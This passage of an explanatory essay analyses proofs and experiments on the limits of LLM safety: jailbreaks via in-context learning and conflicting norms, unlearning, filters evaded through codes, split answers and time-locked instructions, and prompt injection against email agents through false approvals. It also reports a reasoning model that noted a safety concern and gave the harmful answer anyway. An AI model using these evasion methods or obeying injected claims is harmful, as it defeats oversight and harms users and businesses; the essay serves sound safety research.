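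The bad part must also stay bad under every prompt, but the proof uses this condition only for the prompt it constructs from the bad part's own text. It would therefore be enough for the part to stay bad after its own bad text. This is much easier to believe than the full condition, because few writers are so consistent. For example, someone who posts abuse on a forum may be civil when asked about something else.

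The mixture is harder to defend for a chat model. It treats the prompt and the reply as a single text by a single writer, and somebody who has just written a page of abuse will probably write more. But safety training works on replies, and it can teach a model to answer a page of abuse politely. This breaks the link between an abusive prompt and an abusive continuation, as well as making the rude writer rarer at the start. The theorem would then apply only if the mixture still had some other bad part for which the link held. There are too many possible prompts for a developer to rule this out by testing, but the theorem doesn't prove that such a part exists.

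The theorem has two further limits. First, its score covers only the next sentence, which is enough for an insult, but a workable plan for a crime needs many correct sentences in a row. Wolf and colleagues suggest scoring whole paragraphs instead, which would change the values of α and β. Second, the theorem concerns a model with fixed parameters whose output goes straight to the user. It does not cover a separate filter that withholds the output, or mail software that has no function for deleting anything. Other researchers have looked for limits on filters and, in 2026, on training combined with filters.

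### Learning a task from the prompt

The program that prints insults at random is immune to prompting because it learns nothing from its input, which also makes it useless. Millière builds a philosophical version of the argument on this connection between immunity and uselessness, starting from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Before large language models, developers generally had to fine-tune a separate model to translate, summarise or classify text. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, could often do such tasks with only a few examples in the prompt. Given several English sentences with their French translations and then a new English sentence, it would continue with the French.

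Formally, the prompt contains *K* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K), that follow some rule y = f(x), and then a new *x*. The model has to approximate f from the pairs and apply it to the new *x*. Its parameters don't change, so what it learns lasts only while the pairs are in the prompt. Further training on instructions then made models much better at doing this from a plain description of the task, without examples, which lets people control them in ordinary language.

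Millière compares this with ordinary training, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. Several studies suggest that a model does something similar internally when it processes the examples in a prompt, without changing its parameters. He therefore treats prompting as a kind of virtual fine-tuning. He cites an experiment in which real fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs made a model break its rules in more than 99% of test cases. If a prompt can have the same effect as fine-tuning, it should also be able to undo safety training, at least for one conversation. Longer prompts leave more room for this, and developers keep extending the amount of text a model can take in.

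The mixture assumption takes for granted that models shift readily towards whatever their prompts exemplify, and the argument gives a reason why they would. The evidence about the mechanism is weaker, as Millière acknowledges, because most of it comes from toy models. Even if the analogy is right, it doesn't show that a prompt affects a model as strongly as changing its parameters does.

Usefulness also doesn't by itself make a model vulnerable. An assistant has to pick up most tasks from its instructions, but it can refuse the few that its developer forbids and still be useful. Millière therefore needs a further reason why a model can't reliably refuse only those tasks, and he finds one in the aims that developers train into it.

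### Norms that conflict

Developers commonly train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims can conflict. If a nurse asks which common medicines are dangerous together, a full answer is helpful and honest but could also help someone with worse motives. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that the most effective and stubborn jailbreaks exploit such conflicts by making a refusal look like a failure to help. On his account, training gives a model separate dispositions to help and to refuse, and the wording of the prompt determines which prevails.

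Con artists use the same method on people, for instance by posing as a colleague with an urgent deadline. Millière thinks people resist better because they can stop and weigh one duty against another. He borrows an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which someone has to break a promise to prevent a serious accident. The duty to keep the promise is real, but the duty to prevent the accident outweighs it.

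Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have not reliably done the same in tests. When Millière tested the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, it sometimes noted a safety concern in its written steps and then gave the harmful answer anyway. OpenAI trained its model o1 to reason explicitly about safety rules, but o1 still failed against 28% of the attacks in one benchmark. Both models are far behind today's, so these results are evidence about early attempts.

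In 2023, Millière traced the vulnerability to the same ability that makes models useful. In 2025, he recommends giving them a further ability, to detect conflicts between norms and resolve them by reasoning. He reports that o1's training reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, which could not happen if every gain in safety made models less useful. The later paper therefore supports the three-property claim less than the earlier one. Even so, Millière compares the goal to self-driving cars that have fewer accidents than human drivers, which is still a statistical assurance, not a guarantee.

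### Whether training can remove a capability

Wolf et al. and Millière both assume that the unwanted behaviour is still somewhere in the model. This seems to be right for standard safety training. Millière writes that such training "does not actually remove unwanted capacities" but makes them harder to reach with ordinary prompts. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), the usual methods hide dangerous knowledge by changing the model's parameters very little, and the knowledge can come back even by accident.

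"Unlearning" methods, which try to remove a particular ability from a finished model, have a mixed record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current methods fail after an attacker trains the model for just a few more steps. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) attributes such failures to interference with representations that harmful and harmless abilities share. Its method targets only the unwanted representations and comes close to ideal resistance to relearning.

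Another approach is to train a new model to imitate the outputs of one that has undergone unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that this discards the hidden ability while preserving the desired behaviour. It also found that even models trained to match an ideal model's outputs retained abilities that an attacker could recover, so testing a model only from the outside can miss them. Whether unlearning works better than safety training is still contested, according to *ConceptGuard* (2026).

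Most of these tests concern an attacker who can retrain the model, which requires access to its parameters. Somebody who can only type prompts has less power. If an ability returns after a few steps of retraining, the earlier training had only suppressed it, but a prompt still might not bring it out.

Developers can also keep a capability from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. On benchmark questions used as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, the filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times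 as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Those safeguards quickly became ineffective even when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out a test subject, medical knowledge, and also actively suppressed it during the original training. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as one trained with filtering alone. These results count against the idea that training can only hide what a model knows. However, they come from models much smaller than the leading ones, and an attacker with enough text could still teach the subject again.

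According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), removing training data may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. This is plausible, since a model that understands ordinary English already has most of what it needs to be rude. Filtering can also leave traces of the unwanted material in the data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes earlier work in which researchers could still elicit basic French from a model whose training data had seemingly contained none. The two behaviours in the Llama experiment were tendencies of speech, the kind that is hardest to remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about specialised knowledge.

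For such knowledge, the condition that α be above zero matters much less. A model that never learned a fact still gives a tiny probability to the sentence stating it, but it gives similar probabilities to countless false sentences. No prompt can single out the true one unless it supplies the fact or enough information to infer it.

In-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt, makes it easy to supply knowledge that was filtered out of training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)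 makes the same point about systems with search tools, which may retrieve what their developers left out. The advantage to an attacker may be modest there because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, anyone with the search tool could read the material without the model's help.

Removing an ability also makes a model somewhat less useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that unlearning can make models substantially safer but also prevent some good uses of the same abilities. Millière adds that recognising a harmful request often requires the knowledge that the developer would erase.

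In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), researchers made a model unlearn a list of harmful examples. Attacks on those same questions then almost never succeeded, but jailbreaks still succeeded considerably more often. So the researchers instead made the model forget everything outside a chosen domain, including harmless abilities. This cut the attack success rate to nearly 0%, even for jailbreaks, but the model was no longer general-purpose. That rate was also measured only on the attacks they tried.

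## Proofs that no filter can catch every harmful request or answer

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is about a model whose answers go straight to the user. Developers can also add a filter, a separate program or model that checks the prompt before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups of researchers published proofs that filters have limits too, even though recognising harm looks easier than writing answers.

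A filter that blocks everything never lets anything harmful through, so each proof needs a premise about what the filter must allow. How much the proof matters depends a good deal on whether that premise is reasonable.

### Judging a program by what it does

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, separate rules about a text's form from rules about its meaning. Software can exactly enforce a rule about form such as a ban on a fixed list of slurs. A ban on instructions for illegal activities concerns meaning, and Glukhov and colleagues argue that questions about meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can answer all of them correctly, however much time and memory it has.

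Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936, when he showed that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. For any proposed predictor, somebody can write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite. The program loops for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever", so the predictor is wrong about that program.

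In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones that have the same answer for all programs. The same reasoning applies to harmful actions. Suppose a program runs a second program and then deletes the user's files if the second one stops. A filter that always judged such programs correctly would also determine whether the second program stops, which Turing showed no method can do for every program. Language models write code, so a filter that must block all harmful code and no harmless code faces this problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that a finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many of them.

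Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and answer length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* explains that if answers have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, and a complete list of them would be an exact filter. However, no single method produces the right list for every maximum length, and any such list would be far too long to write down. Undecidability therefore rules out a general method for judging programs, but it doesn't show that a particular filter on a particular system must fail.

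Engineers also avoid the problem by verifying particular programs instead of trying to judge every program. For instance, they have proved an operating-system kernel correct. If a program is certain to halt within a known number of steps, a filter can run it in isolation and check what it does. A filter could accept only programs that come with such a bound or proof, but it would then block harmless programs that have neither.

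It is also much easier to stop a harmful action than to predict it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that software can exactly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions by monitoring a program as it runs and stopping it just before it performs one of them. No filter can always tell from the program's text whether it will perform one. Monitoring works only if the software sees every action and can stop it. It doesn't help when the harm lies in giving somebody a text, because the software must then judge the text before delivering it.

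### Codes, and permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem that does cover answers of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden text is just as harmful when translated or put into a private code, if the reader can reverse the change. Suppose a filter permits an answer *a* and forbids an answer *b*. Some one-to-one code turns *b* into *a*. If the user might have the key to that code, *a* might be an encoded copy of *b*, so the filter has to forbid *a* as well. The same argument applies to every permitted answer, so the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

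The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter sees only the answer. Its most demanding assumption is that the filter must forbid anything that could decode to something forbidden. The filter would therefore have to forbid "Good morning", because a codebook could pair those words with a recipe for poison, even though anyone with that codebook would already have the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know in advance which answers they could use, and would need a more general code. They also say that this strict result would not apply to a filter that examines the prompt and the answer together.

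Their third argument, which doesn't rely on codes, is that a filter judges one text at a time, but a user can collect several permitted answers in separate conversations and combine them into something the filter would have blocked. Glukhov and colleagues point to a novel by Isaac Asimov in which several robots, none of which would knowingly harm a human, each take a seemingly innocent step that contributes to a poisoning. Even if a filter allows just two different answers, each reply can carry one bit of information, like a yes or a no. Enough replies could then carry any text, if the model cooperates and nothing checks the prompts. Under those conditions, the filter could prevent this only by allowing a single answer.

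How much this matters depends on what the user already knows. Somebody who can get the model to print any letter of the alphabet can assemble any document, but only if he already knows what it says. An attacker who understands how the parts fit together but lacks one or two of them gains more. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the risk needs assessing case by case. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up, proposes that developers measure how much an answer helps somebody infer dangerous information, instead of whether the answer itself is dangerous. It also concludes that proper defences of this kind "will inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users".

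Glukhov and colleagues describe one design that largely escapes all three arguments. The developer writes a collection of templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with blanks for the people, the date and the time, and the system accepts or produces nothing else. The developer can check each template beforehand because there are few of them, though checking every combination could still be impractical. If the prompts also come from templates and the model always answers a given prompt in the same way, a lookup table can replace the model. Such a table would be more like the mail program with three buttons, and they concede it would be far less useful than a language model.

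### Filters with less computing power than the model

Even where an exact filter exists in principle, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a result of this kind for filters that run much faster than the model. Most working filters do, since a slow one would delay every answer. The filter must also accept nearly all prompts from some large and varied source of innocent ones. The paper proves that for any such source, there can be a model and a supply of harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

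The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. Making a puzzle is quick, but solving it takes a fixed number of steps that have to come one after another, so extra computers don't help. The solver starts with a number *r*, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large number *n*, and does this *t* times. The solution is

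r^(2^t) mod n.

The maker has a shortcut, because she chose *n* by multiplying two prime numbers, *p* and *q*. She can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, let *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so she divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. When *n* has many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the primes or skip the squarings. A large quantum computer could find the primes, but Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles that may resist quantum computers.

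In the proof, each harmful prompt contains an instruction locked by a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the instruction and carry it out, but the filter doesn't, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. It therefore has to accept both or reject both, and rejecting both would break the rule about innocent prompts.

This shows that models exist for which fast filters fail. Ordinary models don't look for puzzles in their prompts, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct may seem contrived. They answer that a filter imposed by an outsider, such as a regulator with no access to the model's parameters, has to work for any model. They add that seemingly contrived weaknesses have been exploited before. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw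 that many people had considered theoretical. These are good reasons not to rely on one fast filter to contain an unknown and possibly malicious model. They apply less strongly to a developer filtering a model it trained itself, although the developer can't easily prove that the model contains no such hidden behaviour.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover any efficient filter, whether it is faster or slower than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In another, the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to it. In both cases, the filter fails because it lacks the key needed to decrypt the message, and no practical amount of extra computing time would help.

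Ball and colleagues prove that efficient filters can also fail when they check answers, even if they see both the prompt and the answer and run for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the proof constructs a new measure of harm as well as a new model. Under this measure, an answer is harmful if it contains a locked message that turns out to be harmful once somebody has spent long enough opening it, which no efficient filter can detect. Ball and colleagues are concerned with harm that is difficult to see in the text, such as a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. The theorem does not cover kinds of harm that are easy to recognise, for which they agree that filters would be trivial to build.

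They conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement, meaning that a weaker system cannot make a powerful but untrusted one safe by checking what goes in and out. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guard for more dangerous systems. If the guard has to be as capable as the system it guards, they ask why we shouldn't use the guard and discard the other system. One possible answer is that a system may be trustworthy when it only approves or rejects proposals, but not when it acts freely on its own.

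*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the version published at a conference, argues that filtering needs computing power comparable to the model's as well as access to the model's internals, and that spending on safety must therefore match or exceed spending on capability. The theorem doesn't establish the claim about spending, because it compares how long a filter and a model take to process a prompt, which has no fixed relation to their developers' budgets. It also doesn't show that a filter as powerful as the model would be good enough. The theorem does support the paper's more limited recommendation that auditors should have access to a model's parameters.

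### Defences that rewrite the prompt

A defence can rewrite a suspicious prompt into a safe one, rather than reject it, and pass the rewrite to the model. *The Defense Trilemma* proves that if such a defence is continuous, meaning that it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it cannot both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe.

In a one-dimensional example, prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's danger equals its position, and every prompt below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence must leave all safe prompts unchanged, including those very close to 0.5, such as 0.4999. If the defence is continuous, it must then also leave 0.5 unchanged, which does not count as safe.

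For the general proof, let *X* be the space of prompts and *f*(*x*) a continuous score for how far the model's response to *x* departs from what its developer wants. The safe set *S* contains the prompts with *f*(*x*) < τ, where τ is the threshold. The defence *D* replaces each prompt *x* with *D*(*x*) before it reaches the model.

1. *D* leaves every prompt in *S* unchanged. Because *D* is continuous, it also leaves unchanged every prompt that safe prompts approach as a limit.
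2. Because *f* is continuous, *S* is open, which means that every safe prompt has some room around it that is also safe.
3. Suppose *X* is connected, or all in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. Then *S* cannot be open and also contain all its limits. At least one limit, *z*, lies outside it.
4. The score *f*(*z*) cannot be above τ, because *z* is a limit of prompts that score below τ. It cannot be below τ either, because *z* is not in *S*. So *f*(*z*) = τ and *D*(*z*) = *z*.

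The defence therefore passes on at least one prompt whose output is not strictly safe. The researchers checked the whole theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

The proof is correct, but its assumptions fit text badly. Prompts are strings of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "delete" and "archive", so the space of prompts is not connected. One of the paper's own counterexamples is a space of just two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, in which a defence has all three properties. The paper argues that a continuous surface can be drawn through any finite set of measured scores, and that the theorem then applies to the surface. But this adds points between the real prompts, and *z* may be one of these added points, which nobody could type.

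Continuity is also an odd requirement for a defence. Adding the word "not" to an instruction can completely change its meaning, so a good defence should sometimes treat two very similar prompts differently. In the picture with the line, a defence could leave everything below 0.5 unchanged and send everything else to 0. It would jump at 0.5, but every output would be safe and no safe prompt would be altered.

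*The Defense Trilemma* also contains a result for finite sets of prompts that does not require continuity. If a defence *D* leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites every unsafe prompt as a safe one, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same prompt, because an unsafe prompt *u* becomes a safe prompt *D*(*u*), which *D* leaves unchanged. This does no harm to honest users. For example, a defence could replace every unsafe prompt with the same request for a polite refusal. That defence would lose information about the attack, so anyone who wants to investigate attacks would have to record the prompts before the defence rewrites them.

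The main theorem guarantees only a prompt exactly at the threshold. If the model's behaviour there is harmless, the researchers concede, the theorem is "true but harmless". Proving that a whole region stays clearly unsafe requires the danger score to rise too steeply near the threshold for the defence to offset the rise. The researchers tested this on a map of how GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, responded to different kinds of prompts. Of the 82 cells they filled in, 66 were unsafe. A smooth defence that met the conditions left 68 cells unsafe, including all three that the theorem predicted. However, the researchers had designed it to move prompts almost parallel to the line between safe and unsafe, so it was hardly a serious attempt at protection. They also simulated discontinuous defences. One that could move a prompt by a single cell left 55 cells unsafe, one that could move it by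 five left three, and one that could move it by eight left none.

The paper lists many approaches that its theorems don't cover, including safety training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters, combinations of defences and human review. Most working safeguards are on that list, so the result is mainly useful as a warning against trying to make a model safe by smoothly rewording its prompts.

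### Training and filtering together

The proofs so far treat the filter on its own. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider a filter combined with safety training. They call training support-preserving if it can change how likely an answer is but never makes a possible answer impossible. Their filters are bounded, meaning they can query the model at most *q* times for each prompt, for instance by sampling *q* answers. They state that for any *q*, there is a rate *c* > 0 such that no such filter can reduce the rate of harmful answers below *c*.

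The proposition cannot be true as worded, because a filter that ignores the model and always prints a refusal makes no queries and produces no harmful answers. It needs a premise about usefulness, such as a requirement that the filter return one of the model's own answers. Even with that premise, support preservation adds little to the argument. Almost all training satisfies the definition, because ordinary language models give every token some probability, but an answer with a probability of one in a trillion trillion is too unlikely to matter in practice. Software that cuts off the least likely tokens falls outside the definition.

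Dutt and colleagues also measured what happens as the number of queries grows. They used prompts about cybersecurity and others from a public collection of unsafe requests, and a keyword test to label the answers as harmful or not. Their simplest filter sampled several answers and returned the one with the lowest risk score. The share of harmful answers fell and then began to level off:

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
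|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other kinds of filter gave similar curves, with slightly higher rates. The rate for a stronger filter, which combined several checks, also stayed above zero. Dutt and colleagues call the remaining rate a "harm floor".

It isn't clear that the floor would remain with more queries. For the largest model, the rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 queries. The paper's theory doesn't predict a floor that remains with unlimited queries either. One theorem, about filters that can obtain only statistical summaries, gives a lower bound proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the harmful behaviour and *m* is the number of queries. This bound shrinks towards zero as *m* grows.

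A simpler explanation lies in how the filters work. Suppose every answer from the largest model had the same independent 24% chance of being harmful, and the filter always picked a harmless answer if it had one. With 16 answers to choose from, it would return a harmful one about once in eight billion prompts. The measured rate was 12%, so at least one of these assumptions is badly wrong. Either the risk score often failed to identify a harmless answer, or the model answered some prompts harmfully almost every time. In the second case, more samples don't help, because the filter has to return one of them. The same condition limited the best-of-*n* result of Wolf and colleagues.

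In this experiment, a filter that could refuse would have scored zero if it had run the keyword test used to label the answers, which is a short program, and refused whenever the test flagged an answer. Real harm has no such test, and Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used keywords instead of human judgement. Their figures are therefore better evidence that picking the least bad of several answers is a weak method than that filters in general are limited.

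### What the proofs imply in practice

The successful proofs differ in how useful they require the filter to be. Ball and colleagues use the least controversial requirement, that the filter accept nearly all ordinary, innocent prompts. *The Defense Trilemma* requires safe prompts to pass through unchanged, or at least with the same score. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* has the strictest requirement, that the filter pass every permitted text, and proves the most general theorem. If a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and nothing permitted exists exactly when the rule for what is forbidden is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

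Most of the infinitely many possible texts are too long or too strange for anybody to want, so a result about infinitely many texts may be less serious than it sounds. The same paper shows that, for any pattern of ordinary use and any small number δ, some filter lets through nothing forbidden and blocks permitted texts less than a fraction δ of the time. This filter passes only the permitted texts in a finite set that covers more than 1 − δ of the use, and blocks every other text. In principle, then, even an undecidable rule allows a strict guarantee with little loss of usefulness. But an assistant's answers are mostly new sentences, so the set would have to be enormous, and somebody would have to classify every text in it correctly.

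Most real filters do the opposite, letting some harmful text through in order to pass nearly everything else. Their average error rate can be misleading when some users are attackers. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least damage that output then does. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter performs on average. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds one time in ten and then causes $1 million in damage, the expected loss is at least $10 per use. The theorems don't provide values for these quantities, and σ in particular has to be measured in tests with determined attackers.

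Better filters would not eliminate the loss of usefulness, either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives both of them the same public advice. It proves that giving advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off, because the attacker can read it too. For example, a filter could correctly classify a list of a water system's weak points as useful to both engineers and saboteurs, but somebody would still have to decide whether to publish it.

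*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends that a rule about the meaning or effect of text state an acceptable error rate, along with the pattern of use and kind of adversary to which that rate applies. Only testing can establish whether a filter meets that rate, and Anthropic has tried to test its Constitutional Classifiers in this way.

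## An email assistant that cannot tell a true approval from a false one

The proofs about filters concern text that is harmful in itself. An email assistant can also do damage by acting on a polite, ordinary message that is false. In his December 2025 analysis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this weakness, called prompt injection, may never go away, although SQL injection, the weakness most like it, largely has.

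Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. A shop's website might build a command by joining its own text ("find the orders of the customer called") to whatever a visitor types in a box. In SQL injection, the visitor types text that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The command is already fixed, so the database can only use the text as a name to look up, whatever the text contains. If the database software works correctly, this guarantees that the visitor's text is never run as a command.

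A language model has no such blank, because the owner's request and the email reach it as one stream of tokens. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but David C regards these methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. The database remedy also works because the visitor's text never has to affect which command runs, whereas someone who tells an assistant to "reply to anything that needs a quick yes or no" wants the emails to affect what it does.

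David C therefore prefers to compare the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority can induce to misuse its own authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, let each user name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file for his output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

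Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not indicate whose authority it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for his own file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he would not have that capability himself. The compiler would therefore not need to judge anybody's intentions.

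An email assistant likewise combines its owner's authority with requests from strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of the confusion. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Capabilities do reduce the impact, since an assistant with no access to the bank can't empty the account. But an owner who wants her assistant to pay refunds has to give it the authority to do so, and it must then decide which requests are genuine.

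One rule that David C finds attractively simple would remove that decision. While a model processes someone's text, it would have only that person's privileges. A customer can't issue refunds, so an assistant reading a customer's email couldn't either. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* (2025) reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

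### Whether a model could keep instructions and data apart

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no model of the usual design can separate the two perfectly. Such a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. Suppose somebody sees one representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

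½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations to 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

For single words out of context, the overlap is obvious. But by the time a model acts, it has combined each word with its surroundings, including the markers that indicate who wrote what, and the two kinds of representation might no longer overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that they still do, which is most of what they needed to prove for the theorem. They also argue that training on finitely many examples can't certify how a model treats every possible way of encoding a message. That is true, but, like Arvan's argument about testing, it doesn't rule out a proof based on how the model works.

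The theorem exempts designs that enforce the separation, for instance by having software outside the model authorise every action. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build some of this separation into the model by rotating the embeddings of data, so that "send" in an email has different numbers from "send" in an instruction. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. The rotation makes the difference easier for a model to use but doesn't force it to do so.

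Even a perfect label would establish only who wrote a sentence. The assistant would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### A refund and the norms that govern it

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that separating instructions from data misses many attacks. In the paper's example, an email asks for a refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The approval is a factual claim rather than an instruction, so an assistant that ignored every instruction from outsiders could still believe it when deciding whether to pay. An assistant that disregarded all such claims would refuse refunds that the head really had approved.

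They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A laboratory may send a patient's test result to her doctor, but the doctor may not pass the same result to her employer. Five parameters describe a flow:

- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about;
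- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow, such as the patient's consent.

In the refund case, the first four parameters may be accurate, with a real customer writing to the shop about her own order to ask for her money back. But the email may misstate the condition, which is that the department head has approved the payment. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of properties. It argues that an action's security depends on who authorised it, not on how the request is worded.

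Even an assistant that identifies all five parameters correctly may misjudge what its owner would want, or treat permission for the first of two requests in a message as permission for the second.

### Why the two error rates add up to one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof compares two possible states of the world. In *w*₁ the department head approved the refund, and in *w*₂ she did not. After the assistant has made whatever checks it can, it has an observation with two parts, the verified evidence *z* and the unverified information *u*:

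O(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*)).

Suppose that O(*w*₁) = O(*w*₂), so the assistant has the same information in both states. It must then pay with the same probability, *q*, in both. It wrongly pays in *w*₂ with probability *q* and wrongly refuses in *w*₁ with probability 1 − *q*, so the two error rates always sum to 1.

An assistant that always pays never wrongly refuses but acts on every false approval, while one that never pays avoids every false approval but refuses all the true ones. Greater intelligence can't reduce the sum of the two error rates, because the assistant can't see the fact that would distinguish a true approval from a false one. The two travellers who typed the same words but meant different Wednesdays presented their assistants with the same problem, except that here somebody may have deliberately made the false approval look true.

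The calculation applies only to requests that look alike, so it doesn't mean that an assistant gets half of all refunds wrong. The shop can also choose which error to risk. Suppose one in 100 of these requests is false, and refusing a genuine one costs the shop $10 in goodwill. On $200 refunds, always paying loses an average of $2 per request and always refusing loses $9.90. On $5,000 refunds, always paying loses $50, so refusing is cheaper. But these results depend on the one-in-100 estimate, and a policy of paying every small claim gives dishonest people a reason to send more of them.

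Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that such look-alike cases always exist. A trusted way to verify the approval would remove them. For example, if only the department head can enter approvals in the company's records, and the assistant can read those records, then *z* differs between the two states and the assistant can get both right.

They argue informally that look-alikes will persist because an attacker can invent any number of situations, while each verification method covers only some. This is persuasive for a general-purpose assistant, which may receive every sort of request that its owner does. It is less persuasive for refunds alone, since a company can decide in advance which approvals count and where to record them. The claim in the paper's abstract that an adversary "can always construct" a legitimate-looking context is therefore stronger than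 the theorem.

### What the experiments found

To test existing detectors, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to generate pairs of business emails that were almost identical in length, tone and content. Only one email in each pair falsely claimed or implied that the assistant already had permission to act. The detectors' AUROC scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless email, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

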